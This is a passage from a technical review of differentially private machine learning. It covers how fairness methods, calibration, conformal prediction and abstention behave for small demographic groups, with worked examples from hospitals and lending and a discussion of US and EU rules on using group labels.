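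The experiments show the same trade-off. On celebrity photographs divided by sex and hair colour, with $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 12, importance sampling cut the accuracy gap by 40 to 60 points and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. On the iNaturalist wildlife dataset, it also narrowed the gap but severely reduced overall accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues attribute this drop to the very small size of the rarest group.

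Balanced sampling can work better with privacy than without it, provided the groups are not too small. A large non-private network can memorise every rare training example regardless of how often each one appears, so extra sampling does little to improve accuracy on new cases. Differential privacy limits memorisation, which keeps accuracy on new cases close to accuracy on the training data, so an improvement for a group in training is likely to carry over to later patients or borrowers.

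### Fairness penalties

A developer can also change what the model tries to minimise. If group $b$ has a higher average loss than group $a$, the training objective becomes

$$\mathcal L+\lambda(\mathcal L_b-\mathcal L_a),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the average loss over everyone and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This amounts to reweighting the records. If group $b$ makes up 1% of the data and $\lambda=0.1$, each of its records counts 11 times as much as before, and each of the others about 0.9 times. The penalty therefore runs into the same problem as oversampling, and the developer must either clip after weighting or add noise to match.

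A penalty also needs group labels, and measuring the groups' losses during training uses some of the privacy budget. Covering many overlapping groups uses more of it. Xu and colleagues note that one method for protecting all subgroups takes so many training steps that its privacy loss would be very high. Tran and colleagues proposed a penalty based on their analysis of clipping and noise, but Esipova and colleagues could not compare it on images because the available code did not scale to them.

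### Learning from a vote among teachers

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) replaces DP-SGD. A hospital divides its private records into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of public, unlabelled examples, and the hospital adds noise to the vote counts. It trains a student model on the public examples with the winning labels, and releases only the student. One patient's record affects only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each example. PATE does not require group labels or gradient clipping, but every label the teachers produce uses some of the privacy budget.

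*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with 500 training images of the 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. PATE was about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s at the same $\varepsilon$. On photographs of house numbers, where the 8 had half as many images as the other digits, both methods got fewer than 5% of the 8s right. Random guessing would get 10%, so the models almost never predicted that digit.

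Adding teachers makes noise less likely to change the result of a vote, but each teacher then sees fewer rare cases. With 10 teachers, each has about fifty examples of the digit 8 to learn from, but with 250, each has two, and accuracy on 8s fell almost to zero. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) also found that PATE can create accuracy gaps. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) identifies the size of the ensemble and the confidence of its votes as key factors.

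*SF-PATE* (2022) combines PATE's teacher models with fairness constraints. On tabular data with $\varepsilon<1$, it was usually more accurate than a DP-SGD method with similar constraints and violated them less. Its average accuracy was within 2% of its non-private counterpart's.

Like pretraining on public X-rays, PATE is of little use where no public examples resemble the private ones.

### Equal accuracy through unequal protection

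Separate clipping bounds also give groups different levels of privacy, though no group falls below the promised level. If the minority's bound is 3 and the majority's is 1, the noise is large enough to hide a change of 3. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the minority's $\varepsilon$ is then the promised value, and the majority's is about a third of that, which means stronger protection.

The review *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) lists a more direct option: giving minority groups a larger privacy budget. Suppose a hospital used $\varepsilon=8$ for a minority and $\varepsilon=1$ for everyone else. Based on the work of Gomez and colleagues, the cap on the share of members an attacker can identify at a 10% false-alarm rate would be almost four times as high for the minority as for the others.

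Weakening privacy protection for minority patients would serve the people whose records are used poorly, since some minorities are already among the most exposed and the better predictions would mainly benefit later patients. Strengthening the majority's protection is easier to defend, though it can also reduce accuracy.

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (October 2025) proposes DP-SGD-S, which can give a smaller clipping bound to groups whose long gradients get them a larger one under DPSGD-F. The paper found that groups with more influence on the model during training were easier to identify in membership attacks, so DP-SGD-S gives those groups smaller bounds. In the worked batch, if each group's influence is averaged over its own records, the minority's bound would be half the majority's, and its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 7.5 to 3.75.

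Exposure is measured by the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect attack. The table gives the difference in advantage between the most and least exposed groups, with $\varepsilon=10$ for both private methods. UTKFace is a set of face photographs grouped by ethnicity.

| Data | Non-private | DP-SGD | DP-SGD-S | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
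| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |

DP-SGD-S made exposure more equal in all three, but lowered accuracy on the images by about two points. It did not help on UTKFace at $\varepsilon=1$, where ordinary DP-SGD had already reduced the difference to 0.24. A stricter privacy budget for everyone may therefore have much the same effect, but it also lowers accuracy. On MNIST, ordinary DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=1$ had a difference of 1.83 and an accuracy of 89.1%.

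In the reported experiments, DP-SGD-S did not worsen differences in accuracy between groups, but it did not remove existing ones. The digit classes were balanced, so that experiment did not test the method on a rare class. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) still describes as a research gap how common fairness methods affect each group's exposure and how that effect interacts with differential privacy. Until researchers fill this gap, a hospital that uses a fairness method should check both accuracy and exposure for each group.

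### Rules on using group labels

Separate bounds, importance sampling and fairness penalties all require a record of which group each person belongs to. Many hospitals have that record, but most US lenders don't. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions, including for the monitoring data that mortgage lenders must collect and for lenders' tests of their own compliance.

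Even lenders that have the data may not be allowed to train with it, because Regulation B also forbids them to consider these characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. A lender could argue that it uses race only in training and that the finished model doesn't take an applicant's race as an input. An opponent could reply that setting a larger clipping bound for Black borrowers' records is a deliberate choice based on race. The same objection applies if the lender estimates race instead of asking for it.

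The CFPB's removal of the effects test in 2026 reduces a lender's legal risk from leaving a disparity alone, but does not lift the restrictions on using race to correct one. Global-Adapt and a minimum clipping bound avoid much of this difficulty because neither uses group labels in training. The lender would still need labels, or estimates of them, to check whether the method had reduced the disparity.

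In the EU, the GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, among other things, but not to data on sex or age. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

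These conditions seem to favour methods that need no labels in training. If Global-Adapt reduced a gap as well as separate bounds did, a provider would struggle to show that it needed every patient's ethnicity to correct the gap, though it could still need some patients' ethnicity to measure it. Deleting the labels afterwards would also make it harder to repeat the correction when the hospital retrains the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. A hospital or lender therefore needs to check which text and dates apply to it.

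## Confidence scores after private training

None of the modified training methods fully closes the accuracy gap, so some patients and borrowers will still get worse predictions from a private model. Accurate confidence scores would reduce the harm, because a doctor who sees a confidence of 62% rather than 95% has a reason to check the prediction. DP-SGD often makes a model overconfident. A simple private correction usually fixes this on average, but it can leave a small group's scores as wrong as before.

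### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if predictions made with confidence $p$ are right a share $p$ of the time:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

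$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose half of a model's predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have an average confidence of 65% and are right 61% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.04=0.07$. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, since calibrated credit scores can still be poor predictors of who will repay.

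### Overconfidence on seven tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) report the broadest test of calibration under DP-SGD in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*. They started from networks pretrained on other data, then trained only a final layer for three image tasks and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, for four text tasks. The table gives results at $\varepsilon=8$. Its last two columns show the ECE after private temperature scaling and private Platt scaling.

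| Task | Accuracy, non-private | Accuracy, private | ECE, non-private | ECE, private | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 |
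| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 |

Private training raised the ECE on every task, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. On QNLI, accuracy fell by about six points while the ECE rose more than fivefold. Stricter privacy made some results much worse. At $\varepsilon=3$ the ECE on SUN397 was 0.281, more than twice its value at $\varepsilon=8$. On MNLI the private model gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to 100%.

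### How clipping raises confidence

A small example shows how clipping can do this. Suppose 100 training patients look identical to the model, and 80 of them have a disease. The model gives them all the same score, which it converts into a probability $p$ of disease. Under the usual loss function, each sick patient's gradient pulls the score up with strength $1-p$, and each healthy patient's gradient pulls it down with strength $p$. The upward and downward pulls balance when $80(1-p)=20p$, which gives the correct answer, $p=0.8$.

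Suppose training now clips every gradient at $C=0.1$. Once $p$ passes 0.9, the sick patients' gradients are too small to be clipped, but clipping cuts each healthy patient's gradient from more than 0.9 to 0.1. The gradients then balance when $80(1-p)=20\times0.1$, so $p=0.975$. The model is now 97.5% confident in a diagnosis that is right 80% of the time, because clipping has shrunk the gradients of the patients the model gets wrong. Noise pushes the score up as often as down, so it moves the balance much less than clipping does.

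Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. On artificial data with a fixed privacy budget, raising the clipping bound from 0.1 to 1 and then 10 greatly improved calibration and hardly changed accuracy. On MNLI, raising the bound lowered the ECE only slightly, but removing clipping while keeping the noise lowered it dramatically. Training without clipping gives no privacy guarantee, so this result helps identify the cause of the poor calibration but can't be used to fix it.

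The researchers also replaced many of MNLI's training labels at random, so even a perfect model would be at most 60% confident. The private model's confidence still stayed near 100%. In the example above, 60 sick patients out of 100 would give a confidence of 93%.

Private models' lower accuracy does not seem to explain their worse calibration by itself. When the researchers stopped training non-private models early, at an accuracy within a point of the private models', the private models still had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE). Other ways of limiting memorisation usually made a model less accurate but better calibrated. Overfitting can't be the cause either, because the private model was about as overconfident on its own training data as on new data.

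However, whether private training seems to harm calibration can depend on when the non-private model stopped training. In the same comparison, a non-private MNLI model had an ECE of 0.036 after six epochs (passes through the data) but 0.187 after eight, which is higher than the private model's 0.166.

### Two changes to the training method

Two earlier studies had tried to prevent the overconfidence during training. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and Long, 2021) proposed global clipping, which resembles Global-Adapt but keeps the length limit $Z$ fixed and discards any longer gradient instead of clipping it. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (Knolle, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) adapted a Bayesian method that treats the weights as uncertain. The adapted version, DP-SGLD, ties the size of the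 noise to a learning rate that falls during training. It also adds a little noise to each gradient before clipping.

| Source | Data | ECE, non-private | ECE, DP-SGD | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.139 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| Bu and colleagues | SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.176 |
| Bu and colleagues | MNIST | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Knolle and colleagues | MNIST | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
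| Knolle and colleagues | Children's chest X-rays | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.083 |

The X-ray result is the most relevant to hospitals. The model classified X-rays as showing bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or healthy lungs. At $\varepsilon=6$, DP-SGD and DP-SGLD were almost equally accurate, at 78.3% and 78.6%, compared with 85.7% without private training.

Global clipping would keep the 100-patient example calibrated only if $Z$ were large enough, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the balance at 80%. If $Z$ were 0.5, the method would discard the healthy patients' gradients as soon as $p$ passed 0.5, and the confidence would then rise towards 100%. In the example batch from the discussion of clipping, a $Z$ just below 10 would discard all six minority records.

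The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. Bu and colleagues report an average confidence of 75.3% and an accuracy of 47.6% for the DP-SGD model. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the two, 0.277, yet they report an ECE of 0.200. Global clipping also lowered accuracy to 43.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on seven tasks, and neither did well. Global clipping lowered the ECE on the three image tasks, for example from 0.154 to 0.102 on Food101, but made almost no difference on text. DP-SGLD was less accurate and worse calibrated than ordinary DP-SGD on all seven tasks. That comparison may be unfair to DP-SGLD, because the researchers used the settings suggested in the original paper without tuning them for the new tasks.

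### Correcting the scores afterwards

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and a raw score $z$, the probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, but its chosen answer never changes. Platt scaling replaces the raw scores $z$ with $Wz+b$, so it has more numbers to learn and can change the answer.

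Zhang and colleagues made both corrections private. They trained the model with DP-SGD on 90% of the records, then fitted the correction with DP-SGD on the other 10%. Each record affects only one of the two steps directly, so the whole procedure has the same $\varepsilon$ as each step. Training on fewer records lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

The two corrections reduced the ECE 3.1-fold on average, taking the mean of 14 ratios, one for each method on each task. Platt scaling averaged a 3.9-fold reduction and temperature scaling 2.3-fold. Temperature scaling gave nearly the same ECE when the temperature was fitted without the noise added for privacy.

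Platt scaling failed on SUN397 at $\varepsilon=3$, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.281 before and 0.283 after. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.018. Platt scaling probably failed because it fits a full matrix $W$ and offsets $b$, which contain about 158,000 numbers for 397 classes, and the private method adds noise to every one.

Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, found the same advantage for small corrections when the records stay on many separate devices. They started from non-private models, so their results concern only the correction. At $\varepsilon=1$ for each user, a single temperature gave the lowest calibration error on five of seven datasets, excluding methods that lowered accuracy. They also tested histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency among people with similar scores.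 On MNIST, plain binning raised the average calibration error per class from 0.77% to 9.4%, while a temperature lowered it to 0.75%.

A correction fitted to one population may not suit another. When Zhang and colleagues tested the private MNLI model on HANS, a set of misleading sentence pairs, it was right only 52% of the time and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.48. Temperature scaling fitted to MNLI data reduced the ECE only to 0.35. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the original data will therefore probably need its own correction.

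### X-ray models with the opposite result

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026), the largest medical study to measure calibration, found lower error with privacy than without it. It used the same five chest X-ray collections as the study of pretraining described earlier, and the table shows averages over them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

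| Starting point | AUROC, non-private | AUROC, ε ≤ 1 | ECE, non-private | ECE, ε ≤ 1 | Brier, non-private | Brier, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 | 0.305 | 0.058 | 0.227 | 0.127 |
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 66.8 | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.117 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 73.2 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.115 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 0.172 | 0.084 | 0.146 | 0.102 |

The private model that started from random weights had the lowest ECE in the table, though it ranked patients barely better than chance. It probably gave almost everyone a probability close to the average frequency of each finding. Such predictions are well calibrated but don't help with diagnosis. It also had a better Brier score than every non-private model in the table. The non-private models ranked patients well, so their probabilities must have been badly scaled, and temperature scaling might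 have corrected much of this.

The model pretrained on chest X-rays is better evidence that private training doesn't have to ruin calibration, because it kept most of its diagnostic ability and had half the ECE of its non-private counterpart. Its ECE is based on the predicted probability of each finding, while the measure in the seven-task study is based on confidence in a single chosen answer. A fair comparison would recalibrate the private and non-private models first.

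Newer training methods make little difference to calibration on easy data. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) compared several private optimisers on MNIST. DP-SGD's ECE fell from 3.4% to 2.3% as its accuracy rose from 94% to 97.5%, and the best method's fell from 3.0% to 2.0%.

### A group hidden by a good average

All these figures are averages over everyone in the test set, so they can look accurate despite a serious error for one group. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its predictions for 1,000 people, and is right for 82% of the 900 people in the majority and 62% of the 100 in a minority. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, but its confidence is 18 percentage points too high for the minority.

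| Group | People | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 80% | 738 | 82% | −2 points |
| Minority | 100 | 80% | 62 | 62% | 18 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80% | 0 |

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, so a hospital that checked only that figure would find nothing to correct. A doctor who relied on the 80% confidence score would expect 20 errors among the minority patients, but there would be 38.

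No single temperature can correct the confidence scores of both groups, because everyone starts with the same score and any one temperature gives both groups the same new score. If there are two possible answers, the majority needs a temperature of 0.91, which raises its confidence to 82%, while the minority needs 2.83, which lowers its confidence to 62%. Histogram binning has the same limitation because it also uses only the score.

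Some private methods check only whether average confidence equals overall accuracy. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, choose the temperature that makes the two equal. They need only those two statistics from each hospital, so they can add relatively little noise. On the most severely distorted images in a standard test collection, the median ECE was 0.029, and it was almost five times as high without correction. In the 1,000-person example, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the method would leave the scores unchanged.

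Clipping could plausibly create such a difference between groups. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with $C=0.1$, learns a separate score for each of two groups. In the first group 82% of patients have the disease, and in the second 62% do, which makes the second group harder to predict. Clipping raises the confidence to 97.8% in the first group and 93.9% in the second, so the scores are 16 points too high in the first group and 32 points too high in the second. A temperature of 2.5 corrects the first group's scores but leaves the second group's at 75%, still 13 points too high.

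Real networks share weights between groups, so this prediction needs testing. Few or no published studies seem to measure calibration by demographic group under differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues mention calibration by group only as related work, and the X-ray study compares age and sex groups by AUROC. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that low prediction error often implies calibration by group without any special effort, so a group that loses a lot of accuracy to privacy also loses some assurance that its scores are calibrated.

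### What calibration by group requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. It starts from a list of groups, which may overlap. Apart from small exceptions, the model must satisfy

$$\bigl|\Pr(Y=1\mid \text{person in }S,\ \text{prediction}=v)-v\bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every group $S$ on the list and every predicted probability $v$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error. Their algorithm searches for a group and a prediction that break this rule, moves those people's predictions towards the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

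Multicalibration reduces overall accuracy only slightly, if at all, and can improve it. In the 1,000-person example, changing the confidence to 82% for the majority and 62% for the minority lowers the average squared error from 0.160 to 0.156. The algorithm also uses differential privacy, though for a different purpose. It queries the same records many times, and limiting each record's influence stops it from fitting chance patterns. Privacy and multicalibration are therefore compatible in principle, given enough records.

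Calibrating scores within each group can take many records. The bound proved by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is proportional to $1/(\alpha^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed calibration error and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound grows about 32-fold. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) finds that halving the average error takes about eight times as many records when the list of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. The factor is about four for overall calibration, or for a fixed, short list of groups such as two sexes and three age bands. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, methods that guarantee calibration within subgroups typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

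Correcting each group's scores separately also requires knowing who belongs to each group. For a US lender, a separate temperature for Black applicants would make race an input to the finished model, which is harder to defend than using race only in training. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies corrections based on estimated group membership. For Black women in the CheXpert X-ray collection, the estimate had an error of 0.020. If that means 2% of all patients were misclassified, the number of mistakes could be large relative to a group that makes up only a few per cent of patients.

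Calibration by group also conflicts with equal error rates across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a simple proof that, when an outcome is more common in one group than another, only a perfect model can be calibrated in both groups and have equal false-positive and false-negative rates. Some fairness methods assume that the scores are already calibrated within each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that when they are not, the share of positive decisions that prove correct can differ between groups by up to twice the largest calibration error.

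### Noise in a small group's correction

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its model is right for one group. It counts the correct predictions and adds Laplace noise to the count to protect the patients. The table shows the typical error in the resulting percentage (one standard deviation, in percentage points) with a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon=1$.

| People | True accuracy | Error from sampling | Error from noise, one count | Error from noise, ten counts |
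|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 82% | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 62% | 4.9 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10 | 62% | 15 | 14 | 141 |

With 100 people and a single count, privacy noise adds little to the ordinary sampling error, and the hospital could detect an error of 18 points. But fitting a good correction usually takes more than one count. Luo and colleagues search for the best temperature by asking several questions about the same records, which divides the privacy budget among them. With ten questions, the noise for the minority is almost as large as the error the hospital is trying to detect. Sorting the 100 people into ten confidence bins is no better, because each bin holds only about ten people.

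Overlapping groups also use up the privacy budget. The hospital can use the full budget on men and again on women because each patient is in only one of those counts. But a 75-year-old woman is in the counts for women, people over 70 and women over 70, so those three counts must share the budget. Holding back a tenth of the data for recalibration also leaves fewer records from small groups for training. A group with 1,000 records would have about 100 for recalibration and 900 for training.

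Maddock and colleagues built a version of binning that averages the new score with the model's original one, giving the original more weight when a class has few examples. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=1$, it avoided the large error of plain binning, but the calibration error stayed at 0.77%, the same as with no correction. A similar rule for small groups would probably leave the 100 minority patients with scores close to 80%.

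## Prediction sets and abstention as warnings

A model can also flag an uncertain case by giving several possible answers, or by giving none and leaving the case to a person. Both kinds of warning can work under differential privacy when there are thousands of records. For a small group, the model may give too few warnings, or so many that it is of little use to that group.

### How conformal prediction works

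Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label the coverage. With an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the method works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration records that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each record as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its true label.
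3. Sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way, and put those at or below the threshold in the set.

With 999 calibration records and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, each new patient's set contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%.

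If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration records, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds for any model, so even a badly overconfident private model gets 90% coverage, though its sets may be large.

The guarantee is an average over the whole population. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a majority with 92% coverage and 100 belong to a minority with 72% coverage. The sets then contain the right diagnosis for 828 + 72 = 900 patients, which meets a 90% guarantee, but they miss it for 28 of the 100 minority patients. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found this problem in hospital records, using models trained without differential privacy. Standard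 conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell below that for several clinically important groups.

The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each group, which guarantees 90% coverage within each one. This requires group labels for future patients as well as for the calibration records.

### Finding the threshold privately

The threshold depends on the calibration records, so it could reveal something about those people even if the model's training was private. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, solved this by dividing the range of scores into $m$ bins and choosing a bin edge at random, with edges near the target rank much more likely than others. The randomness could make the threshold too low, so they raise the target to the quantile

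$$\tilde q=\frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n(1-\gamma\alpha)}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon n}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks to keep $\tilde q$ low. The correction is tiny when $n\varepsilon$ is large.

With 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon=8$, the private threshold hardly enlarged the prediction sets. Private training enlarged them more, because it lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 67%. On chest X-rays, with 1,000 calibration images, median coverage was 90.4%. The researchers trained the X-ray model without differential privacy, so the privacy guarantee covers only the calibration images, although the paper presents the sets as protecting the training images.

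In *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, Romanus and Molinari (2025) find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of scores. At each step they count the scores below the midpoint, add noise to the count and keep the half that seems to contain the target. Because they do not raise the target, their sets are smaller than those of Angelopoulos and colleagues, but coverage can fall slightly below 90%.

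### Training and calibrating on the same records

Holding back calibration records leaves fewer for training, which is especially harmful under differential privacy. Without differential privacy, a hospital can't simply use the same records for training and calibration, because models tend to be too confident about their own training data. Cho and Awan (2026) tried this with a non-private model in *Beyond Data Splitting*, and coverage was 83% instead of 90%.

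Differential privacy makes reuse safer by limiting memorisation, but the privacy guarantee alone ensures coverage of only about $1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha$. With a 90% target ($\alpha=0.1$), that is about 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 26% at $\varepsilon=2$. Cho and Awan prove that no better bound holds for every private method, but they also show that coverage approaches 90% as the dataset grows, under further assumptions about the training and the scores.

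They tested the idea on images of eight types of blood cell. The table compares the less cautious of their two versions with Romanus and Molinari's method, which holds records back.

| $\varepsilon$ | Calibration records | Coverage | Labels per set | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Held back | 89.6% | 2.62 | 32% |
| 0.5 | Reused | 93.4% | 4.20 | 23% |
| 1 | Held back | 90.1% | 1.81 | 54% |
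| 1 | Reused | 89.8% | 1.77 | 55% |
| 2 | Held back | 90.1% | 1.72 | 58% |
| 2 | Reused | 90.0% | 1.70 | 58% |
| No privacy | Held back | 90.0% | 1.15 | 86% |

Reusing the records made little difference at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=2$, but it produced much larger sets at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Privacy had a far greater effect. Even at $\varepsilon=2$, the share of images with a single-label set fell from 86% to 58%. Coverage stayed at 90%, so a hospital that checked only coverage would not notice this loss.

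Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, also reuse the training records. They compensate by lowering the permitted error rate from $\alpha$ to $e^{-\varepsilon_1}(\alpha-\delta)$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the part of the privacy budget spent on training. They report prediction sets that are often smaller than those of Angelopoulos and colleagues, but their proof of 90% coverage needs two extra assumptions about the private threshold.

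### A private threshold for a group of 50

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage for a minority group with only 50 calibration records. The table shows the results of the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, with 100 bins and the best $\gamma$.

| Calibration records | $\varepsilon$ | Target quantile | Position of the target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No privacy | 0.918 | 46th |
| 50 | 8 | 0.972 | 49th |
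| 50 | 1 | 1.27 | 64th, which does not exist |
| 5,000 | No privacy | 0.900 | 4,501st |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.906 | 4,528th |

At $\varepsilon=1$ the method caps the target at the highest of the 50 scores. If the model gave one of these patients' true diagnoses a probability of 1%, the target is 0.99, and a threshold of 0.99 includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1%. The sets will nearly always contain the right diagnosis, but they may also contain most of the wrong ones. By the same formula, the target falls below the cap only once the group has a little over 200 calibration records.

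The newer methods don't solve the problem. Romanus and Molinari's search, at its default precision with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, adds noise with a standard deviation of about 29 to each count. That matters little among 5,000 records, but among 50 it could put the threshold almost anywhere. If the hospital splits $\varepsilon=1$ evenly between training and calibration, the method of Wu and colleagues cannot run for a group of 50, because it requires a permitted error rate above 0.08 and the adjusted rate is only 0.061.

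Small groups are a problem even without privacy because, as Cresswell points out, a threshold based on fewer records is more likely to miss its coverage target. With 50 records, a non-private threshold's coverage of future patients typically varies by about four percentage points either way.

A hospital could instead use data from similar patients outside the group. Zhong and colleagues do this by learning which patients have similar patterns of scores, without using group labels. In their experiments, this narrowed the differences in coverage, with sets smaller than or about as large as those of other methods. A private version would have to use some of its privacy budget to learn those patterns.

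### Abstaining under differential privacy

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) asked how many cases a private model could answer while matching the accuracy of a non-private model that answers every case. The table shows results for the method that usually did best.

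| Images | $\varepsilon=7$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| House numbers | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Under 30% | 20% | 4% |

This method saves copies of the model during training and abstains when many of them, especially late ones, predict something different from the final model. It uses no extra privacy budget, because the DP-SGD guarantee already covers every intermediate model. Training five models and averaging their answers worked worse, because the privacy budget had to be split among them. When abstention was based on confidence alone, the private model could classify only 13% of the traffic signs at $\varepsilon=1$.

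These losses could probably be smaller under private training. Rabanser and colleagues used batches of only 128 images, and earlier private training experiments with pretrained networks reached much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They also argue that privacy makes a model worse at choosing when to abstain, even after accounting for its lower accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time could, with perfect abstention, answer 80% of cases without a mistake. They measured how far each model's accuracy fell below what perfect abstention would give, averaged over every possible share of cases answered. On CIFAR-10, when models used confidence to decide which cases to answer, this average gap rose from 1.9 points without privacy to 20.5 at $\varepsilon=1$.

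The measure does not fully separate abstention from accuracy, though the paper says it does. A model that abstained at random would have a shortfall of 4.9 points if it were 95% accurate and 17.9 points if it were 80% accurate. Some of the increase therefore occurs because private models make more errors.

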